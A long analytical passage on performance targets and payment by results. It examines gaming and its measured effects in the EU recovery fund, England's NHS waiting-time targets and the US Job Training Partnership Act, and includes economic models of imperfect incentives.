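In May 2025 the European auditors concluded that the fund was "not a performance-based instrument". They agreed that it had played a crucial role in Europe's recovery, but wrote that "information on results is scarce, and there is no information on actual costs", in a statement quoted by The Sofia Globe's *European auditors*. Raffaele Fitto, the Commission vice-president responsible for reforms, rejected the criticism. Bonini (2025) reported in *EU* that Fitto said the fund matched money to "performance on the ground" and had accelerated vital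 reforms in employment, education and business.

Fitto's claim is plausible. *The Recovery and Resilience Facility under Next Generation EU*, an academic article, lists payment on fulfilment as one of the fund's main advantages because it gives the EU leverage over the reforms it has recommended to each country. But "accelerated" is a claim about impact, which a list of completed milestones cannot support.

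### What the work cost

A funder that pays by results may not need to know what the provider spent, as long as the result is worth the price. The recovery fund had little information on what was spent or whether the results were worth the price. In *RRF traceability and transparency* (European Court of Auditors, 2026), the auditors examined ten countries and found that most of their governments still reimbursed actual costs when they passed the money on. Six of the ten routinely collected full cost data. The Commission did not ask for the costs of individual measures because it believed it had no legal basis to do so, though the auditors thought the regulation was unclear on this point.

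They examined completed measures in detail in four countries, and most had cost less than the estimates on which the EU had based its funding. This does not necessarily mean money was wasted, since other measures may cost more, and many governments expected their plans as a whole to cost at least as much as estimated. But without costs for each measure, the Commission cannot compare what two countries paid for similar work.

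### Targets rewritten after the claim

A government could ask to amend its plan if objective circumstances had made part of it unachievable. The war in Ukraine, high inflation and the energy crisis gave some governments good reasons to ask. The auditors' report on the 2025 budget, published in October 2026, found the timing of some amendments suspicious. In 13 of 32 amendments, the requirements for a milestone or target changed after the government had requested payment for it, according to Eunews' *Recovery Fund, EU Court of Auditors* (2026). In nine of these, the government asked for the change only after requesting payment. The new requirements matched what the country had already achieved, so the Commission could pay.

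Five amendments removed all or part of a stage of the work, for example by replacing a finished output with preparatory steps. The auditors also found that governments often lacked evidence for the circumstances they cited. Eunews describes the practice as a way of hiding failures, but the findings it quotes establish only the timing and the weak evidence, not the motive.

Whatever the motive, these changes make the number of fulfilled targets less informative. If a government promises 100 renovated schools, finishes 70 and then has the target reduced to 70, the official record shows that it met the target in full. Canada's auditors had warned about programmes that change their targets every year. EU targets could change even after the result was known, provided the institutions that had set them approved.

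### After the deadline

The deadline for milestones and targets has now passed, but the fund's final results are not yet known. The Brussels Times' *The devil in the details* reported that the Commission had paid €237.5 billion of €359.9 billion in grants by the end of 2025, leaving more than €122 billion for the last year. The auditors again gave the fund a qualified opinion, meaning they had found problems, but not pervasive ones. Nine of the 37 grant payments made in 2025 broke the fund's rules or conditions, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Chybovost ve výdajích EU vzrostla na 3,8 procenta, varuje účetní dvůr* (2026). The breaches concerned unmet milestones, public contracts or state aid.

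A further audit examined the results of one part of the fund. Governments had received €49.1 billion to improve public administration, and the auditors identified 400 relevant measures, according to The Brussels Times' *EU financial watchdog clashes with Commission on funding to public administration*. Fakti.bg's *EU has missed the opportunity for structural reforms in public administration* reports that only 36% of the measures the auditors examined had produced significant results so far. Only 43% had suitable result indicators, so some measures may have produced results that nobody measured. Governments had favoured digital projects, which they could finish quickly, over harder changes to how they were run. A fixed deadline and payment for outputs would encourage that choice, although governments might have made it anyway.

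### Paying for outputs when outcomes arrive late

The crisis fund's 2026 deadline was too early for payment to depend on most outcomes. A new hospital, for example, may take years to affect anyone's health. If payment had depended on employment, governments would also have carried risks they could not control, since a recession can cancel the benefits of a good training scheme. They might then have proposed only the safest projects. The auditors themselves accept that impact indicators may not suit the fund's timetable.

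However, the timetable does not explain why one plan could count grants to households that promised to renovate while another required certified renovations, since both had the same deadline. A funder with a short deadline can still pay for the last step that someone can verify in time. It can also record baselines at the start and have independent researchers measure outcomes later, without tying payment to them. Measuring outcomes later matters more for training civil servants than for insulating houses, where an engineer can estimate the energy saved. When outcomes appear within a few years, a funder may be able to pay for them directly, as the funders of Educate Girls did.

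The Commission has proposed an EU budget for 2028–2034 that would largely copy the fund's method of payment. The European Court of Auditors wrote in its annual report for 2024 that the EU should use such methods only when it links funding directly to measurable results and can trace the money to actual costs. Monika Hohlmeier, a German member of the European Parliament, called the 2026 findings on costs and recipients a clear warning for the next budget and asked for "robust indicators", according to Agence Europe's *Transparency and traceability of spending on NextGenerationEU European recovery plan*. The auditors have also reviewed the monitoring system that the Commission proposes for the new budget and, according to Fakti.bg, believe it only partly corrects the weaknesses in how the EU assesses results.

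## Waiting-time targets in the English health service

Unlike most targets in the EU recovery fund, the waiting-time targets that England's National Health Service (NHS) adopted in the early 2000s directly measured something patients cared about. The targets were numerical and had deadlines, and managers who missed them could lose their jobs. Reported waits fell quickly. Some of the improvement came from altered records, and some hospitals neglected patients the targets did not cover. But researchers who compared England with Scotland found that hospitals really had shortened long waits, and a later study found that the target for emergency departments reduced deaths.

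### Star ratings and managers' jobs

The NHS is funded mainly by taxes and is free at the point of use, so patients wait for care instead of paying for it. Someone who needs non-urgent surgery sees a family doctor, waits to see a specialist, and then waits again for admission to hospital. In the early 1990s some patients waited more than two years.

In 2000 the government announced that no patient was to wait more than 18 months for admission by March 2001, and that this limit would fall in stages to six months by the end of 2005. According to *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*, an article from the health economics organisation OHE, the limit reached 18 weeks in 2008. Emergency targets required ambulances to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening (Category A) cases within eight minutes, and hospital emergency departments to deal with a growing share of their patients within four hours.

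From 2001 the Department of Health published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, a local organisation that runs services such as hospitals or ambulances. The rating combined a few key targets with a wider set of indicators. Managers of poorly rated trusts risked dismissal, while those of highly rated trusts gained more independence and could keep some surpluses. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet economic planning.

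The sanctions seem to have improved results. The eight-minute target had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some ambulance trusts still reached only 40% of Category A calls in time. It became a key target for star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reported nearly 70%. In emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, although more people were using them. At the end of March 2003, England reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for admission. The share of waiting patients was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

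### What government by targets assumes

Bevan and Hood argue that this way of running a public service depends on assuming that the part of the work the government measures can stand for the whole, and that gaming does not matter because managers will do little of it or it will do little harm.

Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between indicators that work like dials and those that work like tin openers. Officials can act on a dial's reading, while a tin opener only shows them where to start asking questions. A hospital's death rate is a tin opener, since it may be high because the care is poor or because the patients were sicker. Waiting times looked like dials, but most aspects of clinical quality had no good dial. In the 1990s the children's heart surgery unit at the Bristol Royal Infirmary had a very high death rate. Bevan and Hood point out that a failure of this kind would not have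 lowered a hospital's star rating. They also cite a study of adult intensive care that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and its clinical quality.

The assumption about gaming concerns people's motives, and Bevan and Hood describe four types of people. "Saints" report their own failures. "Honest triers" do not volunteer their failures but do not manipulate figures. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's aims but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject those aims and falsify data to hide what they are doing. St George's, a London hospital trust, was an example of a saint in 2000, when it drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work.

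A government can rely on targets if most managers are saints or honest triers, and if that is still true after it introduces rewards and sanctions. Bevan and Hood doubt that it will be. An honest manager who loses a star while a neighbour gains one by adjusting the records learns that honesty puts a trust at a disadvantage. If a government does not know what kind of managers it has, it cannot tell whether a trust that reports meeting its target has performed well throughout, neglected everything outside the target, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or missed the target and hidden the fact.

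### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

Bevan and Hood take three types of gaming from studies of Soviet industry and look for them in the NHS.

Ratchet effects occur when planners base next year's target on this year's performance. A manager who does very well this year will face a harder target next year and so has a reason to hold back. The economist Alec Nove observed that a wise Soviet director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". As evidence of ratchet effects in the NHS, Bevan and Hood cite only a study of cost targets in the 1990s. The limits on waits for surgery gave managers less reason to hold back, because the government had announced them years in advance and applied the same limits to every hospital.

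Threshold effects occur because a target rewards people for reaching it but not for exceeding it. Weak performers improve, but strong ones can let their work slip, so results cluster near the target. Ambulance trusts seemed to aim to reach 75% of calls within eight minutes and not many more. Critics alleged that some had moved depots from the countryside into towns, where crews could reach more people in time. People in rural areas would then have waited longer.

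A government that tries to prevent one of these effects tends to worsen the other. If it bases each hospital's target on that hospital's past performance, strong hospitals have to keep improving, but managers have a reason to hold back to avoid a harder target later. A single target for all hospitals removes that reason, but gives the strongest hospitals no reason to improve.

Output distortion means reaching a target at the expense of something important that nobody measures. Economists explain it as a shift of effort towards rewarded tasks. In the most serious case Bevan and Hood report, the eye department of a large hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Staff incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and this was probably an underestimate.

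Emergency departments found many ways to meet the four-hour target. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. This may have delayed help for other people, since a waiting ambulance cannot answer another call. A separate target required hospitals to give emergency patients a bed within 12 hours of the decision to admit them or of their admission. In response, one trust put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

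Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, distinguish gaming from outright fabrication. Their classic example of gaming is a Soviet cartoon, possibly apocryphal, in which a factory with a target for tons of nails makes a single enormous nail. This defeats the purpose of the plan, but the reported output is real. Similarly, moving an ambulance depot is gaming, while changing the recorded arrival time is fabrication. Both raise the reported figure without a matching improvement in the service.

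In 1995 the British economist Peter Smith published a broader list of the unintended effects of performance data. The examples below apply the list to hospitals and ambulances, and some are hypothetical.

| Effect | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Neglecting what nobody measures | Delaying follow-up appointments to see new patients |
| Suboptimisation | Meeting a local goal at the expense of the wider service | Keeping patients in ambulances outside a hospital |
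| Myopia | Putting short-term results before long-term ones | Cancelling staff training to meet this year's target |
| Measure fixation | Pursuing the measure instead of its purpose | Counting a trolley in a hallway as a bed |
| Misrepresentation | Reporting false data | Changing a nine-minute response to eight |
| Misinterpretation | Drawing the wrong conclusion from the data | Blaming a surgeon for deaths among unusually sick patients |
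| Gaming | Changing behaviour to gain a strategic advantage | Holding back this year to get an easier target next year |
| Ossification | Avoiding innovation because the measures are rigid | Rejecting a better treatment that no indicator counts |

Smith uses "gaming" more narrowly than Bevan and Hood do. His list also includes misinterpretation, which can mislead a government even when every manager is honest.

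### How a spike reveals gaming

The clearest statistical evidence of gaming came from ambulance records. Response times depend on traffic, distance and luck, so a graph of the number of calls by response time should be fairly smooth near the eight-minute target. In some trusts the number of responses declined unevenly but without a sudden break, while in others it jumped at eight minutes and dropped sharply just after. The Commission for Health Improvement, which then inspected the NHS, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes.

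Suppose a trust answers 1,000 Category A calls and reaches 680 of them within eight minutes. If response times followed a smooth curve, about 100 would fall between seven and eight minutes and about 90 between eight and nine. The trust instead records 170 in the first interval and only 20 in the second. It seems to have recorded about 70 late responses as on time, which raises its score from 68% to exactly 75%.

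A spike does not prove that someone altered the records. If crews round their times to the nearest minute, the graph will have a peak at every whole minute. Crews may also work faster when they know the limit is near. An investigator can separate these explanations by checking whether there were similar peaks at seven and nine minutes, or whether the spike existed before the target mattered. Comparing the crew's times with an automatic log of the vehicle's movements would be better still. For ambulances, the missing calls just after eight minutes strongly suggest alteration, because a crew stuck in traffic usually cannot save a minute at will.

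A peak at the target more plausibly reflects real effort in an emergency department than in an ambulance service, because department staff can see the clock and decide whom to treat next. Bevan and Hood report that emergency department departure times also peaked at four hours, though much less dramatically than ambulance response times did at eight minutes. The same peak appears whether doctors hurry to treat patients who have waited three hours and 50 minutes, which shortens real waits, or nurses record patients as gone while they are still on trolleys, which does not.

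Some gaming does not produce a spike in recorded times just below the target. Ambulance trusts classified anywhere from less than 10% to more than 50% of their emergency calls as Category A, and they did not all start the clock at the same moment. A trust could therefore improve its score through its definitions, even if every time it recorded was accurate under its own rules. Waits for surgery were also less likely to cluster just below the limit, because the limit fell each year. A patient who had waited 11 months in March might be within a 12-month limit but would soon be over the nine-month limit that came next.

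### England compared with Scotland

Waits in England fell while the government was also spending more on health, so the fall alone did not show that the targets had worked. *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared England with Scotland. The two countries had followed similar health policies until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own health service. Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee but did not publish each hospital's waits or punish managers for long ones.

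The researchers subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England, as in the example of the two towns' swimming tests. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that waits in the two countries would have followed the same trend without the targets. Propper and her colleagues found no significant difference between the trends before 1999, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

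| Patients waiting more than | Estimated reduction in their share of the list | Relative to the share in June 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 6 percentage points | About 20% |
| 9 months | About 4 percentage points | About 35% |
| 12 months | 2 to 3 percentage points | About 60% |

Two of the three data sources gave estimates close to these, and the third gave larger ones. The effect remained significant when the researchers allowed for health spending, staff numbers or the population's health, although some estimates became smaller.

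The third source showed that Scotland's published waiting list left out patients who had postponed their treatment, patients whom doctors judged to be a low priority, and some other groups. In December 2002 these groups made up 28% of the people waiting. Scotland met its 12-month guarantee on the published figures but would have missed it under English rules. A country without "terror" could therefore also report a better result than many patients experienced.

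The comparison with Scotland, which had a weaker guarantee, can't separate the effect of England's targets from the effects of publication and sanctions, because England introduced all three together.

### Did other patients pay for the shorter waits?

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) examined who gained from the target regime and whether hospitals had neglected other work. The regime shortened the average wait of treated patients by 13 days, and the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeds, by 55 days. Waits at the short end rose by about a day, so patients who would have waited longest gained far more than the others lost.

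The regime increased non-emergency admissions by 11% and additions to the waiting list by 8%, so hospitals were not shortening their lists by refusing to add new patients. The researchers found no effect on the number of emergency admissions or on how long non-emergency patients stayed in hospital, and no sign that managers had treated people close to the limit ahead of sicker patients. Death rates did not suggest that care had worsened, and some outcomes improved.

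Propper and colleagues found some manipulation of waiting lists. A hospital could suspend a patient who was unavailable or not medically ready for treatment, and the time spent suspended did not count towards the wait. It could also remove patients from the list, for instance because they had died or been treated elsewhere. Both practices had legitimate uses, but managers could also use them to avoid missing a target. They concluded from their measures of quality that the suspensions and removals had not harmed patients' health.

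In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman used emergency department data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. They found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted for the four-hour target. Because the target applied to every English trust, the improvement alone does not show how much waits would have fallen without it.

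In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the peak at four hours to estimate the target's effect. Their method, which economists call bunching, uses the parts of a distribution away from a threshold to estimate what the whole would look like without the threshold, then compares that with what happened. They estimated that the policy shortened affected patients' time in the emergency department by 21 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%. This is a relative reduction, so if ten in every thousand such patients would otherwise have died, between eight and nine would die under the target.

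The target also distorted medical decisions, leading doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them to hospital. These changes alone could have saved lives, but after analysing how ill the patients were and how crowded the hospitals were, the researchers judged that the shorter wait was the more likely reason for the fall in deaths. A rule can therefore interfere with doctors' judgement and still leave patients better off on average.

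### How much of the improvement was real

Inspectors and auditors showed that gaming existed and caused some serious harm, but nobody audited the figures systematically. When the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, checked 41 trusts in 2002, it found reporting errors in 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting in three. The National Audit Office had earlier found that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Bevan and Hood estimate from such studies that 7% to 33% of organisations were gaming their figures, but they say the true extent of gaming is unknown. Their estimate also does not measure how much of the improvement was false.

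The findings on surgery are fairly robust because Propper and colleagues used hospital discharge records as well as the official waiting list. Managers had less reason to falsify the discharge records because the authorities did not use them to check the targets. Both sources showed that England had improved relative to Scotland, but England's long waits fell less clearly in the discharge records than in the published list, possibly because the list treated postponed and suspended cases differently. The official figures probably exaggerated a real improvement.

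In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of patients leaving emergency departments within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had done so. Patients may misremember how long they waited, or start counting from a different moment, but the gap is too large to ignore. Even so, the share of surveyed patients who said they left within four hours had risen from 69% two years earlier.

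Deaths are harder to misreport than waiting times, so the study by Gruber and colleagues is the strongest evidence that a target improved health. But average death rates do not include harm to people who survived, such as the patients who lost their sight or a rural patient who waited longer for an ambulance. On balance, the regime greatly shortened the longest waits for surgery and probably saved lives in emergency departments, but some patients suffered because of how their hospitals met the targets.

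### Audits, removals and the return of rankings

Bevan and Hood proposed keeping targets, since the alternatives had problems of their own, but making it harder for managers to predict exactly what inspectors would check and when. Drivers, similarly, may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are working. The government could publish its procedure in advance and the details afterwards, so that the system remained open to scrutiny. They also wanted regular audits of the underlying data and more in-person visits, partly because staff often tell inspectors things that the statistics don't show.

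These proposals are relevant again because England resumed publishing league tables of NHS trusts in September 2025. The health service has also encouraged trusts to "validate" their waiting lists, which means checking whether each patient still needs treatment and removing those who do not. Removals were already common under the earlier regime, when about 15% of the people who left the English list each quarter did so without being admitted to hospital.

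Validation can make a waiting list more accurate by removing people who have recovered or gone elsewhere, but it may also remove patients who still need care and missed a letter. The total falls whether patients are treated, removed correctly or removed by mistake, so trusts would need to report removals separately from treatments. Auditors could also contact a random sample of the people removed to ask whether they still needed care.

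## Job training in the United States and the timing of outcomes

President Reagan signed the Job Training Partnership Act in October 1982 (Levitan and Gallo, 1988, *A Continued Federal Commitment*). The Act funded training for poor and unskilled Americans until 2000. Its main measures were whether participants had a job and what it paid, which mattered to the people being served, as did the waiting times targeted by the NHS. But the local training centres chose whom to enrol and, within limits, the day on which a participant's result counted. Choosing the day raised their reported employment rate by about 11 percentage points. Researchers who later compared the measures with the results of a randomised trial found almost no relationship between a group's score and how much the programme had helped it.

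### What the centres were rewarded for

More than 620 centres ran the programme. Congress wanted them to give people lasting skills, and the best test of that is the programme's impact on trainees' earnings over many years. Estimating that impact is slow and expensive. The trial covered only 16 centres, yet it took seven years and cost over $21 million (Courty and Marschke, 2003, in *Making Government Accountable*). Training programmes usually track participants' jobs and wages without a control group for the same reason, according to Barnow's *The Role of Performance Management in Workforce Investment Programs*.

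The Department of Labor judged centres mainly by their trainees' situation at "termination", the day a centre formally discharged them. The most important measure was the share of the year's discharged adults who had a job on that day. Other measures included their average wage and the centre's spending per trainee employed.

For most measures, the department started from a level that three-quarters of centres had recently exceeded, then adjusted it for local conditions. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) reproduces the calculation for 1987, when the starting point for the adult employment rate was 62.4%. Each extra percentage point of local unemployment lowered a centre's standard by about 0.6 points, and each extra percentage point of welfare recipients among its trainees lowered it by about 0.3. An otherwise typical centre with unemployment two points above the national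 average and ten points more welfare recipients would have had a standard of about 58.4%.

Centres that did well received larger budgets. The average award was worth 7% of a centre's training budget, and the largest 57%. States set their own rules for awards. Georgia paid the whole award to any centre that met its standards, Illinois paid more for better results up to 40% above the standard, and New Jersey ranked its centres against one another. Centres could spend up to 30% of an award on staff pay, but managers at 11 of the trial's centres told Courty and Marschke that they never used it for bonuses. Managers had other reasons to want awards, which paid for more training, improved their professional reputations and gave local politicians something to boast about.

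### Choosing the day of discharge

Job training often has no clear end date. Someone might finish a course in office work and then attend a job-search workshop, so staff needed some freedom to decide when a trainee had left. Under an earlier federal programme, some centres had abused that freedom by keeping people enrolled for two or three years after their last contact. In response, the department required centres to discharge anyone who had received no services for 90 days.

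Centres still had three months in which to choose a discharge date. If a trainee had a job when his training ended, the centre did best to discharge him immediately, because about a quarter of such trainees were no longer in the same job three months later. If he had no job, the centre did best to discharge him on the day he found one, or on day 90 if he still had not. Using data from the trial, Courty and Marschke (2004) found in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* that centres on average followed this pattern. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) reports that this strategic reporting raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

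For example, a woman who finished training on 1 March, worked in a warehouse for two weeks in April and was unemployed again by May could count as a success. She would have counted as a failure if the centre had been required to record her status on 1 March or 1 May. The 47.0% is also an unfair measure of the programme, because people need time to find work after a course. A fixed date a few weeks after the course would have allowed for that without letting the centre choose each person's best day.

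Centres also had a choice when the programme year ended on 30 June and they still had unemployed trainees whose 90 days had not run out. A centre with a standard of 64% might, for example, have discharged 200 people and still have 30 unemployed trainees on its books.

| Employed among the 200 | Rate so far | Best choice for the 30 | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75% | Discharge all 30, since the centre will still pass | 65.2% |
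| 136 | 68% | Discharge 12 and carry 18 into next year | 64.2% |
| 120 | 60% | Discharge all 30, since the centre has already failed | 52.2% |

In the last case the centre can no longer meet this year's standard, so it discharges the 30 likely failures now to keep them out of next year's results. Courty and Marschke found that real centres behaved in much the same way, discharging unemployed trainees sooner when the centre was far above or far below its standard. This would be hard to explain if centres had delayed discharges only for the trainees' benefit.

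### What the timing cost

If choosing the discharge date had changed only the reported rates, the department could have corrected for it by setting higher standards. It already did so to some extent, because it based the standards on the rates centres had reported in earlier years. The main losers would then have been centres that discharged people promptly.

Courty and Marschke concluded that timing discharges also made the training worse. Trainees gained less in earnings at the centres that timed discharges most. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, and people who trained in June gained less than others. The researchers think that staff took time away from training to track trainees and manage the year-end figures.

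The comparison between centres is fairly weak evidence, since it covers only 16 centres and a badly run centre might both manipulate its figures and train people poorly. The June results are more persuasive because they coincide with the strongest incentive, although people who trained in June may have differed in other ways.

### Moving the measurement date

From 1990 the department replaced the discharge-day measures with "follow-up" measures of employment and earnings over the 13 weeks after discharge. It wanted centres to teach lasting skills instead of placing people in whatever job they could get quickly. The longer period also made the exact day of discharge less important.

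Courty and Marschke then surveyed managers at centres that had taken part in the trial. Nine of the 11 who answered the relevant questions said that caseworkers had begun monitoring trainees until the end of the follow-up period. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing during those weeks, and caseworkers pressed employers to keep trainees until the third month. All the managers said that their centres neither contacted trainees nor offered them help after that. Some of this support may have done lasting good, since a person who keeps a job for three months may well keep it for longer. But the support stopped when the follow-up period ended, which suggests that centres provided it partly to improve their measured results.

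The department also abolished the cost measure because officials believed it discouraged longer courses. Marschke found that centres then offered more vocational classes, but earnings gains fell because these classes had less effect on earnings than the other main types of training. The move to follow-up measures seemed to encourage more useful training, so the two reforms partly offset each other. The cost measure had apparently done some good by discouraging an expensive service that achieved little, although Heckman and colleagues add that it may also have led centres to cut corners.

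### Choosing people who would succeed anyway

A centre could also improve its figures by enrolling people who would soon have found work anyway, which evaluators call cream-skimming. Because the measures were averages, a centre interested only in its score would have enrolled only the most promising applicant and left the rest of its budget unspent. Mississippi paid part of its award money to centres that spent at least 85% of their budgets, possibly to counter this incentive. In 1988, nine of the 16 states in the trial rewarded centres for enrolling people from groups that struggled to find work, such as school dropouts.

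Heckman and colleagues report evidence that cream-skimming was an important feature of the programme. But they also found that eligibility rules, people's own choices and whether people had heard of the programme helped to explain who took part. Courty, Kim and Marschke found that when the reward for enrolling a group rose, centres enrolled more people from that group, including some who were likely to have weaker results.

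Whether cream-skimming, or selecting strong applicants, does harm depends on who benefits most from training, which the employment rate does not measure. For example, training might raise an unemployed welder's chance of finding work from 90% to 95%, and a school dropout's from 20% to 45%. Choosing the welder would give the centre a higher employment rate, but the dropout would gain five times as much. If training instead helped most when people already had some skills, the centre would do more good by choosing the welder.

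### Testing the measures against a randomised trial

The National JTPA Study involved about 20,000 people at 16 centres that had volunteered to take part. After staff accepted applicants, researchers randomly assigned them either to a group that could use the programme or to a control group that could not for 18 months. Follow-up surveys asked about work and earnings after about 18 months and, for a smaller sample, about 30 months.

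A trial can estimate the average effect on a group but not the effect on any one person. In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) therefore divided the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups, defined by characteristics such as race, education, recent work, welfare receipt and training centre. They estimated the programme's impact on each subgroup by comparing its treatment and control members, adjusting for the roughly two in five treatment members who never took part. They also calculated each subgroup's average result on the performance measures. If the measures were good proxies for impact, the subgroups with the best results should also have gained the most from the programme.

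The table gives the estimated difference in 18-month earnings impact between subgroups whose results differed by the stated amount. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Difference in the performance measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage at discharge $1 higher | −$578 (304) | +$465 (395) |
| Employment rate at discharge 10 points higher | −$12 (94) | +$254 (138) |
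| Weekly earnings after 13 weeks $10 higher | −$37 (88) | +$67 (74) |
| Employment rate after 13 weeks 10 points higher | +$151 (148) | +$258 (249) |

The researchers made the same comparison for impacts on employment and for the 30-month period, which gave 32 estimates in all. Of the 16 estimates for women, 15 were negative, meaning that subgroups with better scores tended to gain less. Of the 16 for men, five were negative. Only one of the 32 was statistically significant at the 5% level, and it was negative. No measure explained more than 13% of the variation in impact between subgroups. Measuring results 13 weeks after discharge instead of at discharge usually weakened the relationship, which does not support the department's hopes for its 1990 reform.

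A second method compared the whole range of earnings in the treatment and control groups. It assumed that training did not change how people ranked by earnings, so someone who would have earned the median without training would also earn the median with it. On this assumption, women in the bottom fifth gained nothing over 18 months, because they had no earnings with or without the programme. Most other women gained about $800 each, with larger gains near the top. Men's gains were also fairly even across the earnings range. Choosing stronger applicants would therefore have made little difference to the total benefit, except among the lowest earners.

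Heckman and colleagues concluded that the short-run outcomes had "essentially a zero correlation with long-run impacts" on employment and earnings. They also found that cream-skimming, or choosing the people most likely to get jobs, probably caused only modest gains or losses in efficiency. Caseworkers seem unable to predict who will benefit most, so cream-skimming may have little effect on the average benefit.

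The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship, and "long-run" here means at most two and a half years. The comparison also cannot show whether the standards made staff work harder. Extra effort that raised every trainee's earnings by $100 would have raised the impact on all the subgroups equally and left the relationship between scores and impact unchanged. But of the six other studies the researchers reviewed, four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results. The most favourable results came from a scheme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. All its participants received much the same training for the same occupation, which may be why early results predicted later ones better.

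### Why stronger incentives can make things worse

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained part of the problem with a model in which an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. A bonus for the measured tasks encourages the worker to do more of them, but if the tasks compete for her time, she does less of the others. If the unmeasured work is essential and she would do a reasonable amount of everything for a fixed salary, it may be best to pay no bonus. For example, a school that pays teachers for arithmetic scores may get less teaching about citizenship than one that pays a flat salary.

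The economist George Baker modeled how strong a bonus should be when the measure is imperfect. An agent chooses how much effort to put into each of two tasks, a = (a₁, a₂). The value to the funder is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, where f is the value of a unit of effort on each task. The measure is g·a, where g is how much a unit of effort on each task raises it. Effort costs the agent |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂²)/2, and the funder pays b for each unit of the measure.

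The agent maximises b(g·a) − |a|²/2, and so chooses a = bg. The surplus is the value produced minus the cost of effort, or b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2. It excludes the bonus payment because that only moves money from the funder to the agent.

Let the first task be placing people in jobs quickly and the second be teaching them lasting skills. The two are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1), but the measure records only placements, so g = (1, 0).

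| | Effort on each task | Measure | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus b = 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bonus b = 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Best possible effort | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the bonus doubles the measure and eliminates the surplus, because the extra placements take more effort than they are worth. The smaller bonus and the best possible effort produce the same measure, so a funder who sees only the measure cannot tell them apart. No bonus on this measure can produce a surplus above 1/2. In general, a bonus can achieve at most cos²θ of the possible surplus, where θ is the angle between f and g. Here θ is 45 degrees, so the maximum share is one half.

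The same model can represent the timing of discharges. The first task is training people, and the second is watching for the best day to discharge them. Only training has value, so f = (1, 0), but both tasks raise the measure, so g = (1, 1). The agent puts effort b into each task, and the surplus is b − b². A bonus of 1 would be ideal if the agent could not game the measure, but here it produces no surplus. The best bonus is 1/2, which produces a surplus of 1/4, half of what would be possible without gaming.

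These models give one reason to expect Goodhart's law to hold. Courty and Marschke later compared how closely the follow-up measures were related to the programme's real goal before and after the department began rewarding performance on them. Heckman and colleagues report that Courty and Marschke found some evidence that the relationship weakened.

### What later programmes changed

The Workforce Investment Act of 1998, which replaced the 1982 act, measured employment and earnings six months after people left the programme. Centres had less control over this result and gained less from a quick placement. The new system also brought back cost measures. In its early years it compared each person's earnings before and after the programme. This seems closer to measuring impact than an employment rate does, but people often enter training just after losing a job or having their hours cut, so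 their earnings would tend to recover anyway, as the troubled families' problems did.

Selection remained a problem. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, the congressional audit agency, concluded that local staff might be choosing whom to help mainly to meet their targets. *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* recommends changing the rules regularly, because staff keep learning where the measures are weak. Koning and Heinrich (2013) describe some governments that went further and replaced performance-based contracts for private providers with a return to fixed payments, which is consistent with Holmström and Milgrom's result.

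The government also commissioned a randomised evaluation of the new programme, but the study cost more than $20 million and its final results took over a decade. *Federal Job Training Fails Again*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of such programmes, says the evaluation found the training largely ineffective at raising earnings.

A job training programme in New Orleans worked better. The city randomly assigned low-income workers to it, and *Outcome Mechanisms for Improved Employment and Earnings through Screened Job Training* (2021) reports that it raised their earnings. In the first nine months, they earned more both in new jobs and with their existing employers. After that, the gains came mainly because they were more likely to stay with an employer at the higher pay. A 13-week measure could have recorded the early raises, but it would have ended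 far too early to show whether the workers kept their jobs.

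## Educate Girls in Rajasthan and payment for measured learning

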